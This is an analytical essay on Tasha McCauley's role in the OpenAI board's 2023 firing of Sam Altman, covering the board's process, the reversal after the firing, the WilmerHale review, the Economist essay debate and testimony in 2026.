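The directors did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side before they voted. Field and Lopatto also noted, citing Toner's testimony, that the board did not pull the two men's human resources files or seek the views of Microsoft, other investors or customers. Sutskever and his helpers had picked out the human resources documents in the memos.

Two people who had supplied the case against Altman later criticised how the board handled it. Murati, who changed sides within days, testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the affair "amateur city" in testimony reported by California Insider, though his main complaint was that nobody would give him a straight explanation. AIChief's *Still Watching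 Tasha McCauley's Deposition?*, relaying coverage by The Verge, suggests that the directors had poor legal advice but leaves open whether they sought any. *The New Yorker* reports that they followed legal advice to keep the public message short, so they had at least some by the time of the announcement.

The reliance on Murati is a more serious problem. Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from her and that he "fully believed" what she told him. The memo alleged that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up programme he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was apparently passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. He never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on the meetings between Murati and Altman that the memo described as retaliation. His memo suggested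 that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he could not recall discussing this with any of them. By 2025 he had concluded that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

Part of McCauley's case withstands this objection. She did not need Murati to tell her about the India test or about what she herself had said of Toner, and Toner had used documents to check the GPT-4 approvals. The objection is strongest against the claims about culture and management, where McCauley relied on other people's reports. She also already distrusted Altman, which made it less likely that she would ask what a screenshot left out.

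The directors answered that Altman would have blocked them if they had warned him. Sutskever testified that he kept the memo from Altman because, if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The fear had some basis, since Altman had tried to remove D'Angelo in April and Toner in the autumn, and the dismissal would fail if he won over even one of the four. Each extra interview also increased the risk that someone would tell him.

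That is a good reason for not warning Altman before the vote, but a weaker one for making the dismissal final at once. The same four directors could have suspended him without notice, then questioned him, Kwon and Yoon while an interim chief executive ran the company. Altman might have rallied the staff against a suspension too, but McCauley and her colleagues would have been asking employees to wait for an inquiry rather than accept his dismissal.

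## The days after the firing and her later explanations

On Friday 17 November 2023 the directors announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples. Over the next five days they lost the staff's support, then their interim chief executive, and finally all but one of their seats. Reporters and witnesses mostly describe what "the board" did rather than what individual directors did. McCauley herself has supplied two details about these days, which are what she heard about Altman's calls to employees and what she thought of the man who became the new chairman.

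### Why the directors gave no detailed reasons

Hagey's explanation is that the directors were protecting a source. In a passage that the blogger Manton Reece quotes, she writes that they felt they could not reveal that Murati had given them some of their most detailed evidence. They had also "banked on Murati calming employees while they searched for a CEO". Naming her would have told the staff that their new leader had helped bring about Altman's firing.

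This explains only part of the directors' silence. The directors had learned about the India test, the missing GPT-4 approvals and the Startup Fund without Murati's help, and could have described all three without exposing her. Mowshowitz adds that secrecy about Murati cannot explain why they withheld their reasons from her when they asked her to run the company. Legal advice to keep the announcement short probably also played a part.

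According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup." Because she heard this secondhand, her testimony is better evidence of what the directors thought they were facing than of the callers' exact words.

At one meeting, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing, resign, or watch the executive team quit. Sutskever described a meeting, perhaps the same one, at which the executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent, but did not attribute that view to McCauley. Sutskever accepted that a nonprofit with a duty to humanity might in some circumstances have to sacrifice its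 own company, but he thought OpenAI was nowhere near that point.

### Murati's change of side

By Sunday evening Murati was working to bring Altman back. Field describes 78 text messages between the two over the next 14 hours. At about 2:30 on Monday morning Altman asked whether things looked good or bad, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." She told him the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you", and that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". She was the first to sign the employees' letter.

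Mowshowitz interprets Hagey's account as showing that the directors lost Murati's support largely because they communicated so badly. But according to the texts, they had given her their reasons by early Monday, and she still wanted Altman back. She had supplied much of the evidence, so the reasons can hardly have surprised her. Perhaps the explanation came too late, after the staff had made up their minds.

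Toner blamed Murati, who she said "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise that "she was the wind". Toner testified that Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, though Murati could have done much of that herself by telling her team what she had told the directors.

Murati said her complaints about Altman were "completely management related", and she has never withdrawn them. Field and Lopatto report her testimony that the problems continued after he came back. But she also thought the firing had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that the board's process was neither trustworthy nor transparent. She could reasonably believe both that Altman managed badly and that removing him in this way would do more damage. Her change of side therefore counts against the dismissal as a remedy, but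 not against the facts she had reported. It is still a serious criticism of McCauley and her colleagues. They could not expect employees who had seen none of the evidence to defend their process when the person who knew the evidence best would not.

### The talks with Anthropic

During the first weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff. Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. According to Field and Lopatto, the directors discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive, and Toner called a merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

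Sutskever gave the fullest account in his deposition. He did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. She told the directors about the proposal on a call. Both Amodeis joined a second call, where they were excited but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" and did not want a merger. The other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive.

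He gave evidence about the group, not about McCauley individually. Asked whether all the others supported the idea, he said that "at the very least, none were unsupportive", which could describe an enthusiast or someone who only wanted to hear more. He could not remember for certain whether anyone had advocated a merger.

The merger talks lasted "extremely briefly" and are poor evidence that the directors fired Altman to hand OpenAI to a competitor. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone for longer than any other director is known to have, opposed the merger. But the directors' willingness to consider it suggests they had no settled plan for who would run the company.

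### The bargaining over a new board

Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it would not work. Altman also asked why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back" if it was about to appoint someone else. If he was right, the directors had considered reinstating him well before they gave in.

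Microsoft's job offer gave the staff an alternative to OpenAI. The directors had the legal power to keep Altman out, but they could not stop employees from leaving. Heath reports that Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated in a text that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. Nadella testified that he wanted Altman and Brockman to join Microsoft rather than start a new competitor.

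Under the settlement, Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, became chairman of the board, and the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers joined him and D'Angelo on it. On 22 November Fortune (2023) reported that the board seats of McCauley, Toner and Sutskever were still under negotiation. All three left the board. Altman got his job back but did not immediately get a board seat.

McCauley had doubted Taylor's independence from Altman since the earlier search for directors. She said in her deposition that she had "more context" on him than on Summers. Taylor and Summers later wrote that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. She may have accepted a chairman she distrusted because the alternative was a company without staff, so her agreement is weak evidence that she trusted him. In Taylor's favour, he had apparently raised his connection to Altman himself,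 and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

The two books differ on why the board gave way. Hagey emphasises its failure to persuade executives and employees, which its silence made worse. Hao, according to Fortune (2025), puts much of the responsibility on Sutskever and Murati for acting too slowly to consolidate their power and win over key executives. Her criticism is hard to apply to the weeks before the vote, when any executive they approached might have warned Altman. It applies better to the first weekend, when he already knew he had been fired.

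Mowshowitz's blunter explanation is that Altman, unlike the directors, was willing to see OpenAI destroyed. This fits Sutskever's statement that he withdrew his support for the firing "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed".

McCauley is a secondary figure in both books. Hao attributes the main failures to two other people. Hagey's account leaves McCauley partly to blame for the silence if the directors chose it together, but in the published summaries and quotations Hagey does not single her out as the person behind it or as an opponent of it.

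### The WilmerHale review and the March 2024 statement

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board, led by Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including McCauley and Toner, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, and several of them favoured the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the announcement of 17 November had accurately described the directors' reasons, that they had acted within their "broad discretion", and that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

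WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which does not rule out that the conduct could have justified it. The special committee went further, expressing full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined the board.

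McCauley and Toner responded with a short joint statement. They said they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable, and they hoped the new board would hold OpenAI to its mission. The statement shows that McCauley stood by the decision, but they did not describe any incident in it, so it is unclear from the statement which facts mattered most to her.

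The WilmerHale review is hard to assess because OpenAI released only a summary. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the aftermath was that OpenAI had not told the public what really happened. McCauley's doubts about Taylor also bear on the review, since he helped lead the committee that received and judged its findings. Yet WilmerHale had far better access to documents and witnesses than any journalist, and it did not simply side with Altman.

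The new board also adopted reforms that addressed some of the failures McCauley had encountered. It strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which might have received a report like the one an employee gave her about India. It elected three more directors, all women, which Fortune (2024) suggested might answer criticism of the all-male board that followed the crisis.

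### The Economist essay

In the essay of 26 May 2024 McCauley and Toner put the firing into a wider argument about regulation. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes its central claim. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) and the technology site The Decoder report other parts of it. The argument runs as follows:

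1. The two directors had joined OpenAI hoping that its unusual structure could keep a company to a public mission.
2. OpenAI was a favourable test case. "If any company could have successfully governed itself" while developing advanced AI safely and ethically, they wrote, it would have been OpenAI.
3. Altman worked against the board's oversight and fostered a "toxic culture of lying". Given the board's duty to "provide independent oversight", they stood by his dismissal.
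4. After his return he regained his board seat and senior safety staff left, both bad signs for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance.
5. They concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", so governments must regulate AI.

Jan Leike, joint head of the team working on how to control highly intelligent AI, was among those who left. He resigned that month, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Hetzner, he also complained that management had no intention of giving his team the resources it had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike's complaint supports the essay independently, because he was in a position to know how OpenAI treated his work and had no part in the board's decision.

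### The reply from Taylor and Summers

Within days, Taylor and Summers replied in *The Economist* that they did not accept the two directors' claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that their first step on joining the board had been to commission an outside review, and that Toner and McCauley had given it "ample input". They said the review rejected the idea that any AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman.

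They also said that in six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and collegial with his managers. They pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reports that they also gave assurances that the board was taking steps on safety. They agreed with McCauley and Toner that AI needs effective regulation.

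The point about ChatGPT is strong because it makes management's silence look more like a misjudgment of what would interest the directors than a plan to deceive them. Their good experience of Altman is weaker evidence. A chief executive who has just survived a dismissal for lack of candour has good reason to be candid with the next board, so his behaviour towards Taylor in 2024 is little evidence of what he told McCauley in 2023.

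The AI researcher Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, calls the passage on safety a straw man, because the old board had complained about candour and never cited an immediate safety issue. He is right about the public announcement, but three of the six incidents that McCauley later accepted as factors involved the joint safety board. She seems to have worried that the directors could not rely on Altman to tell them the truth about safety reviews, and WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety does not quite capture that concern.

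### The testimony in 2026

The Mendocino Voice reported that McCauley appeared nervous and at times spoke haltingly in the recording the jury watched in May 2026. Her remarks about a "culture of lying" closely matched the essay's wording.

The match shows that McCauley had held this view since at least May 2024, but it is little evidence that the view is correct, because she knew the culture secondhand. Murati, who worked at OpenAI every day, was less sweeping in her own deposition. She described a chief executive who put off decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

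McCauley also testified about profit incentives. Lopatto, who watched in court, thought this was "neither here nor there" for deciding whether anyone had made promises to Musk about his donations. That objection concerns the testimony's relevance to Musk's lawsuit, not its truth. Axios reported that Taylor was also a witness at the trial, but his detailed answer to McCauley and Toner is the one he published with Summers two years earlier.

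### One chief executive or every AI company

McCauley's two explanations imply different remedies. If Altman's dishonesty caused the trouble, a more honest successor could have made the nonprofit structure work, but that successor would have faced the same pressure if the cause was profit incentives.

The incidents before the firing mostly support a judgment about Altman. Attributing an invented opinion about Toner to McCauley would have helped him control the board, but it had no direct connection with profit. Mowshowitz, who thinks the firing was justified, also believes OpenAI could easily have moved forward under someone else if Altman had not threatened to destroy it. If the directors lost because they explained themselves badly, as Hagey's account suggests, a more skilful board might have won.

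Some evidence of commercial pressure predates the crisis. In her document of September 2022, Murati wrote that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and that to Altman "it didn't matter how we got to this number". Heath quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers say that Microsoft had made the same sum a condition of its next $10 billion. The filing is partisan, but Murati was writing at the time, for Altman to read. Neither document shows that the revenue target led Altman to withhold anything from the directors.

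The five days after the firing support the general claim much better. Employees held shares worth billions of dollars, and Microsoft, which had its own investment to protect, offered to hire them. Not everyone who signed the letter did so for money. Sutskever, who had about $4 billion in vested shares, testified that he was not worried about losing them, and many employees may have admired Altman or wanted to save their work. Still, the shares and the job offer would have put pressure on any board that tried to remove a popular chief executive, whether or not he was honest.

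Hao's book reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. According to a summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, she argues that the material demands of building advanced AI gradually hollowed out OpenAI's founding ideals. Hagey's account, at least as Mowshowitz reads it, is mainly about one man's conduct, so it gives less support to the essay's general claim.

OpenAI's defenders argue that commercial money supports the mission. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough of it to develop safe and powerful AI. At the trial, one of OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked Schizer whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford to pursue. This is a good argument that profit can pay for a mission, but it does not address McCauley's worry about who enforces the mission when it conflicts with profit.

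The essay's weakest claim is that if OpenAI could not govern itself, no company could. OpenAI had good intentions and a nonprofit in charge, but its board was badly protected. Employees held half of its last six seats, and directors had no safeguard against sudden removal. An article in the legal publication Lawfare argues that fairly simple changes, modelled on independent government agencies, could improve internal oversight. These include protecting directors from removal and changing their incentives.

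McCauley and Toner wrote only that self-governance cannot "reliably" withstand the pressure. One prominent collapse is reasonable evidence for that, though it cannot show that every such design would fail. The law professor Roberto Tallarita (2024) had warned policymakers in March 2024 that relying on corporate self-regulation of AI could be "a fatal mistake". He was an outsider writing about Musk's lawsuit, but he was drawing on the same company.

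The proposals in *Lawfare* would have made it harder for Altman to push Toner or D'Angelo off the board. They would have helped McCauley less in the last days of the crisis, when the threat came from employees who were free to resign and had an offer from Microsoft. To withstand that kind of threat, a company would have to change both what its directors do and what its staff stand to lose when the board removes a chief executive.
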